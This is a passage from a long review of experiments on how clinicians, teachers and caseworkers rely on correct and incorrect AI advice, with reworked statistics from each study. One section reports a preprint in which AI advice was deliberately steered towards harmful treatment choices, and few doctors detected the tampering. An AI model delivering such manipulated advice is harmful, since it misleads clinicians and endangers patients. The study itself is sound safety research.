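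The AI still did more good than harm. The pathologists missed carcinoma in 35 readings with the AI, while their average sensitivity of 82.7% without it implies about 54 misses. They also missed carcinomas by relying on the AI too little. In 15 readings, the AI correctly identified a carcinoma, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist called it high-grade dysplasia. Accepting the AI's answer in those 15 readings would have prevented three times as many errors as ignoring it in the five where it misled a pathologist.

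Wrong AI readings can also mislead experienced staff. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum a common DNA test needs to work. The experts abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer for its right one 29 times. Even so, their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12.

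Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 reversals as 7% of 560 estimates, but that total includes images on which the AI was right and images on which the expert was wrong from the start. When a wrong output contradicted a right answer, the experts must have abandoned their answer more than 7% of the time. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common (19 with it and 19 without), but it made the resulting errors larger, averaging 28 points compared with 19.

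Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much more accurate AI in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without the AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without it and 91.7% with it. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and in 93 of those 120 the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error.

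That is 78%, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only in the other 12 had the pathologist switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. The 78% looks as alarming as the results for mammograms only if the unaided readings are ignored. Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings, so their experiment can't show how many of the errors were switches of this kind.

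Underreliance caused far more errors than overreliance. The AI alone was right in 97.7% of the readings, six percentage points more than the pathologists who had its help. The published figures imply that they rejected a correct AI diagnosis in about 340 readings, nearly 7% of those the AI got right. Given the AI's accuracy and the 22% of its errors that the pathologists corrected, their check would have improved on the AI's accuracy only if they had rejected fewer than one in 200 of its correct diagnoses.

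### Differences between readers

The effect of AI assistance varies widely between radiologists, which an average doesn't show. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, some with AI predictions and some without. They measured error as the distance between each estimate and a reference probability, on a scale of 0 to 100. With AI, average error fell by 1.4 points for the radiologist it helped most and rose by 1.3 for the one it harmed most. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these shifts are large enough to change how a radiologist compares with colleagues. After an adjustment for chance, which accounts for some of the spread, error fell by about 0.5 points for the half who benefited more and rose by about 0.4 for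 the other half.

Yu and colleagues could not predict which half a radiologist would belong to from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging or previous use of AI. Nor could they predict it from how well the radiologist read without AI. Weak readers can seem to gain from AI because someone who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays will probably do better on them next time, with or without help. When the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another, the link between the two disappeared.

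AI predictions within 20 points of the truth reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average, while predictions more than 80 points off increased them by nearly 17 points.

In other experiments, experience did protect people from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulging arteries. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that more experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimate less weight.

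These findings can be reconciled with those of Yu and colleagues, because appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs as well as resisting wrong ones. A senior radiologist who gives AI little weight will avoid some of its errors but also forgo some of its help, and the two effects may cancel out. In the lung study, where the AI was nearly always right, junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones only 4.4. The performance of less experienced readers therefore depends most on whether the AI is right. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, cites another 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

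Radiologists also differ in how they respond to AI outside the laboratory. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American health system who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged and others accepted nearly all of them, even after years of use. Seniority is thus a poor basis for deciding who can safely review AI outputs. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the particular system, on cases like those the hospital sees.

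### From the test set to the clinic

Experiments that include unaided readings for comparison can show that a wrong AI output caused a mistake. They are much less able to show how many patients would be harmed, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong in practice. Two thirds of the mammograms that Taib and colleagues used showed cancer. In North American screening, about 0.4% do, according to Wolfe, a Harvard researcher on visual search quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

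A test set that contains many AI failures gives those failures far more weight than they would have in a clinic. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 40 have cancer, and the AI marks 34 of the cancers. If readers behaved as they did in the eye-tracking study, they would find about two of the six unmarked cancers instead of four. AI support would offset this loss if it helped them find two more of the 34 marked cancers, which would raise their detection rate for marked cancers by about six percentage points. Screening trials with real patients can measure whether it does.

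Radiologists may also be worse at catching unmarked cancers in a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, than they were in the experiment. Wolfe notes that people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes less common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that a reading list with an unusual number of cancers may unconsciously change how readily radiologists flag an abnormality. On the other hand, radiologists in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answer. Bernstein and colleagues gave their radiologists, who had a single frontal X-ray and no medical history, less information for challenging the AI than they might have at work.

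A few sessions can't show how reliance develops over years. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun checking them less carefully. Agreement rates alone can't show which happened, but an experimenter could find out by planting errors at the beginning and again two years later.

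## Doctors given wrong diagnostic and treatment advice

A radiologist who doubts an AI mark can look at the scan again, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis gets a fluent argument, which she has to check against the patient's history, the test results and her own knowledge. To find out how well doctors do this, researchers use written cases called vignettes, to which they can attach wrong advice without endangering real patients.

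### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

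Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could use conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half the doctors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that a trained doctor should be able to spot. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. The main score covered the doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. A second score covered only the first-choice diagnosis, with full marks for the best answer and half marks for a reasonable alternative, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

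| Score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The main result, a loss of 14 points, is an estimate of what the gap would have been if the two groups had been alike in the factors the analysis adjusted for. This adjusted gap is larger than the raw one, so the group with flawed advice probably had a slight advantage by chance, which is not unusual with 22 doctors in each group. The interval, from about 8 to 20 points, is a better guide than either single figure.

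Both gaps understate the effect of one piece of wrong advice, because they average over six cases and the advice contained errors in only three. If the flawed advice did no harm on the other three, the loss in reasoning score on the affected cases was twice as large, about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the errors was probably larger still.

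Even so, the doctors did not always follow the advice. If the planted errors made the recommended diagnosis wrong, a doctor who accepted everything would have got three of the six cases right, or 50%. The group's first-choice score was 76%, which implies about 62% on the cases with flawed advice if they did as well as the other group on the rest. That is better than the radiologists in the mammography experiment did when the suggested category was wrong, although some of these doctors avoided the errors by not opening the advice.

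The gap is hard to interpret because the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. The doctors with error-free advice may have done well partly because of it. Suppose doctors without any advice would have scored 75% for reasoning on the three flawed cases. Then about ten points of the 23-point raw gap would come from help that only the error-free group received, and 13 would be damage done by the errors. If doctors without advice would instead have scored 62%, the errors did no damage. The 20-hour course clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors, but since everyone had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

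### Wrong information or automation?

In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not of automation in particular. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter or from a confident colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers would have to show that doctors are less likely to accept the same mistake when it comes from a person.

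That would take at least four groups of doctors. Two would get right advice and two would get wrong advice, with identical wording within each pair. The researchers would tell one group in each pair that the advice came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague. Then

effect of automation = (score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right advice from a colleague − score with wrong advice from a colleague)

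If wrong advice lowers doctors' scores by 28 points whatever its source, automation adds no further harm and the objection is correct. If the drop is 28 points when the advice comes from an AI but only ten when it comes from a colleague, the other 18 are due to the belief that a machine produced it. Adding a fifth group that gets no advice would also let researchers measure separately how much wrong advice lowers scores and how much right advice raises them.

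Qazi and colleagues had only the two AI groups, so the objection is a sound criticism of how they interpreted their result. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used a design closer to what is needed. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to diagnose and treat written cases of urinary tract infection before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, but it was presented to some doctors as an AI prediction and to others as a dipstick test result. Researchers could use the same method with an error planted in the signal and a colleague in place of the dipstick.

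Doctors may follow wrong AI advice because they defer to a machine, or because they would have believed the same advice from anyone. The patient gets the wrong treatment either way, but the right remedy for a hospital that counts on doctors to catch AI errors depends on the cause. If doctors trust a machine more than they would a person, teaching them where it fails might help. If they are simply bad at resisting a plausible wrong answer, they need time and a habit of reaching their own diagnosis first, and a human second opinion could mislead them in the same way.

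### Labels that outcomes contradicted

Doctors at work also see what happens to their patients, so they might discover from experience that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in two experiments with a total of 223 doctors recruited online. The doctors imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug of unknown effectiveness. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

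The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they had, so the drug was worth giving to everyone. A doctor could find this out by comparing treated with untreated patients under each label.

The doctors treated 89% of the patients with the high-sensitivity label and 56% of those with the low-sensitivity label. They afterwards rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50, and gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

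The reason this is a hard test becomes clearer from the recoveries that an average doctor would have seen. These follow from the treatment rates and the recovery rates built into the task:

| AI label | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | All recoveries out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Low sensitivity | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 |

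More of the patients with the high-sensitivity label recovered, but only because the doctors had treated more of them. For each doctor, about five fewer patients recovered in the low-sensitivity group than in the other group. By acting on a false label, the doctors produced results that seemed to confirm it. In a hospital, a wrong treatment-response score could go uncorrected for the same reason, since doctors can't see whether the patients they don't treat would have responded.

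In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients with the high-sensitivity label and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness for the two groups at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, although the correct rating was zero. These ratings were almost the same as for the drug that worked. The doctors seem to have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, and to have taken little account of how often untreated patients did.

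Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias and confirmation bias (looking for evidence that fits what one already believes) both contributed. Their design can't isolate the effect of automation, because every doctor saw labels attributed to an AI. But some of their evidence supports the view that wrong information is enough to produce the effect, even when people don't trust AI especially. In an earlier study of theirs, members of the public did the same task without being told explicitly that the labels came from an AI, and showed the same pattern. And in the first experiment with doctors, those who thought the AI more reliable, or who had warmer attitudes to AI in general, were no more inclined to follow its labels when deciding on treatment. If special faith in machines were driving the result, there should be some such link, though a sample of about 100 could miss a weak one.

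The evidence available to each doctor was also thin. With about 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other, recovery rates would differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time by chance, so a doctor who began by trusting the labels had no proof that they were wrong. Such trust could explain why the average ratings differed by almost 20 points. Chance can't, because it would have favoured either label equally often. The trust was understandable, since the doctors had no patient histories and knew nothing about how the system worked, and Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed that someone had validated it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that doctors don't discover a system's faults unprompted than that they would ignore a clear warning. A hospital that wants to know whether a score predicts response to treatment should compare outcomes across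 all its patients, because a single doctor's cases are too few and her own decisions distort them.

### Advice steered towards harm

A 2026 preprint reports a much larger effect in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe strokes, brain injuries and similar emergencies. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by the physician Brian Hudes, describes how the researchers gave 225 doctors written cases with AI advice, some of which they had deliberately steered towards a harmful choice. In the targeted decisions, doctors made a harmful choice 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was aligned.

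Only two of the 225 doctors detected that someone had manipulated the advice. The other 223 didn't accept all of it, since about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful. A doctor can reject a bad recommendation and assume it was an ordinary mistake. A doctor who doesn't suspect tampering has no reason to report the system or distrust its next recommendation, so each colleague who uses it has to catch the harmful advice independently.

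Steered advice is chosen to lead the doctor towards a particular harm, unlike an ordinary error. The 49.4% is therefore a better guide to what could happen with a compromised system than to what happens when a system makes unintended errors. The rate of harmful choices was only 2.0% when the advice was sound, so it is unlikely that the decisions were simply too hard for the doctors.

Like Qazi and colleagues, the researchers compared good AI advice with bad AI advice. Neither study compared bad AI advice with the same advice from a person, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection requires. A senior colleague recommending the same harmful treatments might have been just as persuasive, or more so. Outside medicine, researchers have labelled identical errors as coming from either an AI or a human.

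### Doctors who improved on poor advice

Doctors don't always follow wrong advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends how to support circulation in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Compared with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received, the system's recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases, where the patient has other illnesses or the signs conflict. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with advice in one of three forms.

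Doctors who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the system, they would have chosen it in 31.8%. Doctors who saw less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, chose the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a plain recommendation, even a poor one, prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment, and that they then adapted it selectively.

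This result and the neurocritical-care result seem to conflict because the two studies made different comparisons. Sivaraman and colleagues compared the doctors with the bad advice, while the neurocritical-care researchers compared doctors given bad advice with doctors given good advice. Roughly half of the decisions in each experiment were acceptable, with 56% optimal in one and 51% not harmful in the other. These measures aren't equivalent, but neither suggests that doctors are helpless against bad advice or that they are a dependable safeguard.

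It is also easy to improve on advice that is right less than a third of the time. In the formula for joint accuracy, *a* is 0.318, so the check helps whenever *r*/*s* exceeds about 0.47. Even doctors who wrongly changed right recommendations at twice the rate at which they corrected wrong ones would have improved on the system.

The doctors in the sepsis experiment were judging treatments in their own specialty and could depart slightly from a recommendation without rejecting it, both of which may have helped. The timing of the AI's answer also seems to matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which a convincing explanation for a wrong AI answer did not lower physicians' accuracy, but physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Vinas and colleagues always showed the label first.

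### Newer models and rarer errors

Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial of prompts that encourage doctors to check the AI's advice. That trial used ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases. Vinas and colleagues used only labels, with no model.

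The age of a model would matter greatly in a study of how often AI is wrong. It matters less here, because the researchers decided which outputs were wrong and measured what doctors did with them. A better model makes such cases rarer without making doctors any better at handling them. The total loss can be written as

average loss = share of recommendations that are wrong × loss on each wrong one

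In the Pakistani trial, half the cases came with flawed advice and the loss on each of those was about 28 points, which gives the average loss of 14. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong and doctors reacted in the same way, the average loss would be 1.4 points. At one in 200 it would be 0.14, which a hospital might reasonably accept in return for the benefit of right advice. The lower error rate would not help patients whose doctors still received wrong advice, because the loss in each of those cases would still be about 28 points.

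The loss from each wrong recommendation may also grow as models improve, since people watch less closely when errors are rare. And the remaining errors may be harder to recognise than those experimenters plant. The Russian news report *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) describes a study in which Israeli researchers tested six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 225 vignettes about whether a patient needed a test or treatment. They paired similar-looking cases that called for opposite answers. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need a scan, while a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may well need one. The models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6%.

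Most of the unnecessary recommendations concerned two tests, thyroid ultrasound and routine electrocardiograms. The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology give conflicting guidance on small thyroid nodules. In the same disputed cases, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time. A doctor who consulted only the second model would probably see nothing odd in its answer, since one of the guidelines might support it. Qazi and colleagues planted errors that a trained doctor should be able to spot, but training helps much less when specialists disagree. In those cases, asking a second model may be the quickest way to discover the dispute.

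## Teachers and caseworkers given wrong grades and answers

The trials with doctors did not show whether people defer to machines in particular or would believe the same mistake from anyone. In an experiment with Greek teachers, researchers tested this by attaching the same wrong grade to pupils' work and changing only who had supposedly given it. A second experiment, with caseworkers in Los Angeles, varied how often a chatbot was right, so it can measure both overreliance and underreliance in the same people.

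### One wrong grade, two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 working teachers across Greece one pupil's exercise in the teacher's own subject, already graded 5 out of 10. About half the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had given it. A list beside the pupil's work marked each of five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect. The 5 was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct parts and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct part and deserved a 2. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

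Goulas and colleagues measured the result with what they call the grading fairness gap:

fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

The gap is 3 in either version if the teacher leaves the 5 in place, and 0 if the teacher enters the fair grade.

| The suggested 5 was | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
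| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The main finding is that the gap for harsh grades was 22% larger under the AI label. This is the adjusted difference of 0.302 points divided by the 1.386-point gap under the colleague label (the published text and table differ slightly in the third decimal). The raw averages differ by about 14%. The adjustment accounts for chance differences between the groups in subject, county, age, education and how generously each teacher graded a practice exercise. Both figures are correct and fall within the confidence interval of roughly 8% to 36%.

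If few teachers went above 8, a pupil who deserved an 8 received about 6.6 on average after a colleague's wrong grade and 6.4 after the AI's. Most of the shortfall therefore occurred whichever label the teachers saw. The AI label accounts for about 13% of it on the raw figures and 18% on the adjusted ones. This largely supports the objection that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised about doctors, that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, although the AI label did add to the shortfall when the grade was harsh.

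The experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the 1.4-point gap the incorrect suggested grade of 5 caused. Some teachers might have given a grade other than 8 without it. No teacher saw a correct suggested grade, so the experiment also can't measure underreliance.

Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient grades equally well under both labels, but the average gap was still 1.8 to 1.9 points, compared with 3 for a teacher who changed nothing. This was larger than the gap for harsh grades. Deference to the suggested grade could explain this, but so could a dislike of giving any pupil 2 out of 10. The lenient result alone is weak evidence that the AI label makes no difference, because the interval for the label's effect includes one as large as that for harsh grades. However, a model that combined the two versions did find a significant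 difference between them.

### Why teachers left harsh grades standing

After grading, the teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness and good intent, and on whether they could understand the reasoning behind the grade. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular perception:

effect through a perception = (effect of the AI label on the perception) × (effect of the perception on the gap)

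For harsh grades, Goulas and colleagues attribute 0.218 points of the adjusted difference (73%) to the grader's perceived ability and 0.143 points (about 47%) to its perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because teachers who rated the grader highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the others. The researchers suggest that harshness makes an AI grader look competent, so teachers leave its grade alone.

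This explanation works only if the AI label raised perceived ability. Goulas and colleagues say it did when presenting the analysis, but elsewhere they report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, with a smaller difference in the harsh one. Megalokonomou supports the second account in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), saying that teachers rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague. If higher ratings make teachers defer more, lower ratings for AI can't explain why they deferred to it more. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so those who had just left a 5 in place had a reason to describe its source as able. The experiment is good evidence that the label had a modest effect on harsh grades, but it doesn't establish why.

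The teachers' distrust of AI did not protect pupils. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, but here too, trust was a poor predictor of how much they relied on it.

The AI label increased the gap for harsh grades most among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who rated their technological literacy highly (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). The effect was small and not significant among science and mathematics teachers, older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. Teaching experience made no significant difference.

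The figures reported in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* compare how each group of teachers treated an AI's grade with how it treated a colleague's. They don't show that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers are the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, as Monash says. The difference could be large among younger teachers because they are unusually ready to correct a colleague. Goulas and colleagues also caution that the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap. The results are therefore weak grounds for a head teacher to choose reviewers by age or subject.

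### Real graders err in both directions

If teachers do defer more to harsh AI grades than to lenient ones, a school needs to know which kind its software tends to give, because this varies between systems. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI grader gave handwritten university exams 0.68 marks more than the human grader on average, although the two sets of total scores correlated at 0.97. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared three models with university instructors on 3,041 grades. On average, DeepSeek-V3.2 graded 0.55 points lower than the instructors, Qwen-flash graded 1.28 points higher, and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite was almost exactly in line with them.

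All three models' grades correlated at about 0.8 with the instructors' grades, so a school that chose by correlation would see little difference between them. Correlation shows whether a grader puts essays in roughly the right order, so a grader that takes two points off every essay still correlates perfectly with the right grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models could correlate equally well with human scores and still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. An upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, so a teacher who has learned that the software grades generously may be wrong after the next update.

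A school can find errors in grading software that a teacher can't see from one essay at a time. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that comparing the software's grades with human grades on 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the correctable error. Rescoring the same 20 essays at intervals caught four of the five shifts in grading that followed a version change.

Experiments with invented pupils can't show how often teachers pass on such errors at work, but a dataset from a German university course may help. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) includes instructors' grades for students' research proposals and, for the second year, whether the instructor had support from a language model. Researchers could use it to compare assisted with unassisted grading of real coursework.

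### Caseworkers with chatbots of varying quality

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studied caseworkers at nonprofit organisations who help people apply for food assistance from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). These caseworkers don't decide applications, but a client they tell that she doesn't qualify may never apply. SNAP's rules are complicated, and each caseworker also covers many other programmes.

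The researchers gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions based on mistakes that government offices often make in SNAP cases. A control group of 31 answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had generated the suggestions beforehand with language models, and SNAP experts helped select the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one. The researchers varied which of the two they showed to simulate ten chatbots, with accuracy ranging from 53% to 100%.

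Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with suggestions did better at every level of quality. The second column below averages the chatbots' accuracy over the caseworkers in each group:

| Simulated chatbot | Average chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality (53–73% right) | 63% | 57% | 6 points |
| Medium quality (80–93% right) | 87% | 73% | 14 points |
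| High quality (96–100% right) | 98% | 76% | 22 points |

To see what wrong suggestions did, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong answer. They classed the questions as easy, medium or hard according to how well the control group had done on them:

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
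| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%. Gosciak and colleagues call this a fall of about two thirds, though it is closer to 60%. Most caseworkers in the control group knew these answers, so many of those who saw a wrong suggestion must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right. This kind of overreliance is the most avoidable, because these caseworkers already knew enough to catch the error.

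The size of the fall is uncertain. There were only four easy questions, and they counted as easy because the control group happened to do well on them, which may exaggerate the fall. But accuracy fell similarly on three questions the researchers had chosen in advance for everyone to answer. Caseworkers got 58% of those right without a suggestion and 25% with a wrong one.

### The underreliance plateau

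Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, then began to lag, and the gap was wide above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers could have matched the chatbot by accepting every suggestion. The gap was largest on hard questions, where caseworkers answered only 65% correctly even with a chatbot that was always right.

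The word "plateau" might suggest that people start to resist a chatbot once it becomes very good. They may simply have behaved in the same way throughout. Over all the questions, caseworkers chose the right answer 78.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 18.5% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates stay the same whatever the chatbot's accuracy, *a*, then

caseworkers' accuracy = 78.7% × *a* + 18.5% × (1 − *a*)

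The formula gives 56%, 71% and 77% for the three groups, close to the 57%, 73% and 76% that Gosciak and colleagues observed. Even with a perfect chatbot, it gives only 79%, because caseworkers reject about one right suggestion in five. Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots. If the formula is right, a better chatbot gives caseworkers more right suggestions to reject, so the gap between its accuracy and theirs widens even if they behave the same way.

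The caseworkers corrected 18.5% of the chatbot's errors and spoiled 21.3% of its right answers. Under the break-even condition, checking at those rates improves on the chatbot only if it is right less than about 46% of the time, and all the simulated chatbots were far more accurate than that. Comparing the two rates is a little unfair to the caseworkers, since correcting an error meant finding the one right option among four or five, and the wrong suggestions came on harder questions than average.

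Which mistake is more common depends on the chatbot's accuracy. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. At that accuracy, caseworkers would reject about 18 right suggestions and fail to correct about 12 wrong ones in every 100 questions. If the chatbot were right less than 79% of the time, uncorrected errors would outnumber rejected right suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that unused right suggestions will be the larger problem as chatbots improve, and these figures support that conclusion.

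Seeing the chatbot make mistakes can't explain most of the rejections. Nineteen caseworkers had a chatbot that made no mistakes, and another 15 had one that made a single mistake, at question 43 or 44 of 45. Inattention doesn't explain much either. Although 37% of participants failed a difficult attention check, those who passed it also scored only 77% with the best chatbots.

The caseworkers had great difficulty telling a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it really was was only 0.04, or almost no relationship. On average, they thought about 76% of the suggestions were right. Someone who expects a quarter of the suggestions to be wrong will naturally try to reject those, and if she can't recognise them she will reject right ones. On hard questions, caseworkers without help got 22% right, about what they would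 have scored by guessing, so even by their own 76% estimate, caseworkers with a chatbot would usually have done much better to accept its suggestion.

### The pilot in Los Angeles

Nava, an American company that builds technology for public services, developed the real chatbot and also reported the results of its pilot. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes the 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, who works at Nava, also co-authored the experiment with simulated chatbots, and a third of the caseworkers in that experiment had taken part in the pilot.

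About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time, and was higher at sites where staff took an active part in training and had support from colleagues and managers. The evidence on whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome was inconclusive.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average. This estimate seems to be based on the experiment, in which suggestions of any quality raised accuracy from 49% to 70%, a relative increase of 44%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a catalogue entry for the full report, attributes the gain to the experiment and the pilot together, so readers could think that caseworkers had given real clients better answers. In the experiment, experts had vetted the suggestions and participants did not have to work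 out what to ask. When the researchers put 89 of the questions to the real chatbot without answer options, as a caseworker would, its accuracy fell from 85% to 76%.

Caseworkers in the pilot could also ignore the chatbot by not opening it. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some needed it so rarely that they forgot about it, while others felt that they already knew the answer or preferred official websites. A caseworker who does know the answer is not underrelying on the chatbot by skipping it. But the experiment gives some reason to doubt caseworkers' confidence, because those who took part got a quarter of even the easy questions wrong without help.

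Some caseworkers feared that the chatbot's rules were out of date and wanted every answer to show when Nava had last updated it. Gosciak and colleagues note that recent federal legislation removed SNAP eligibility for many groups of immigrants, including refugees. An answer that was right before the change could now lead a caseworker to encourage an application that will fail.

### What people could verify

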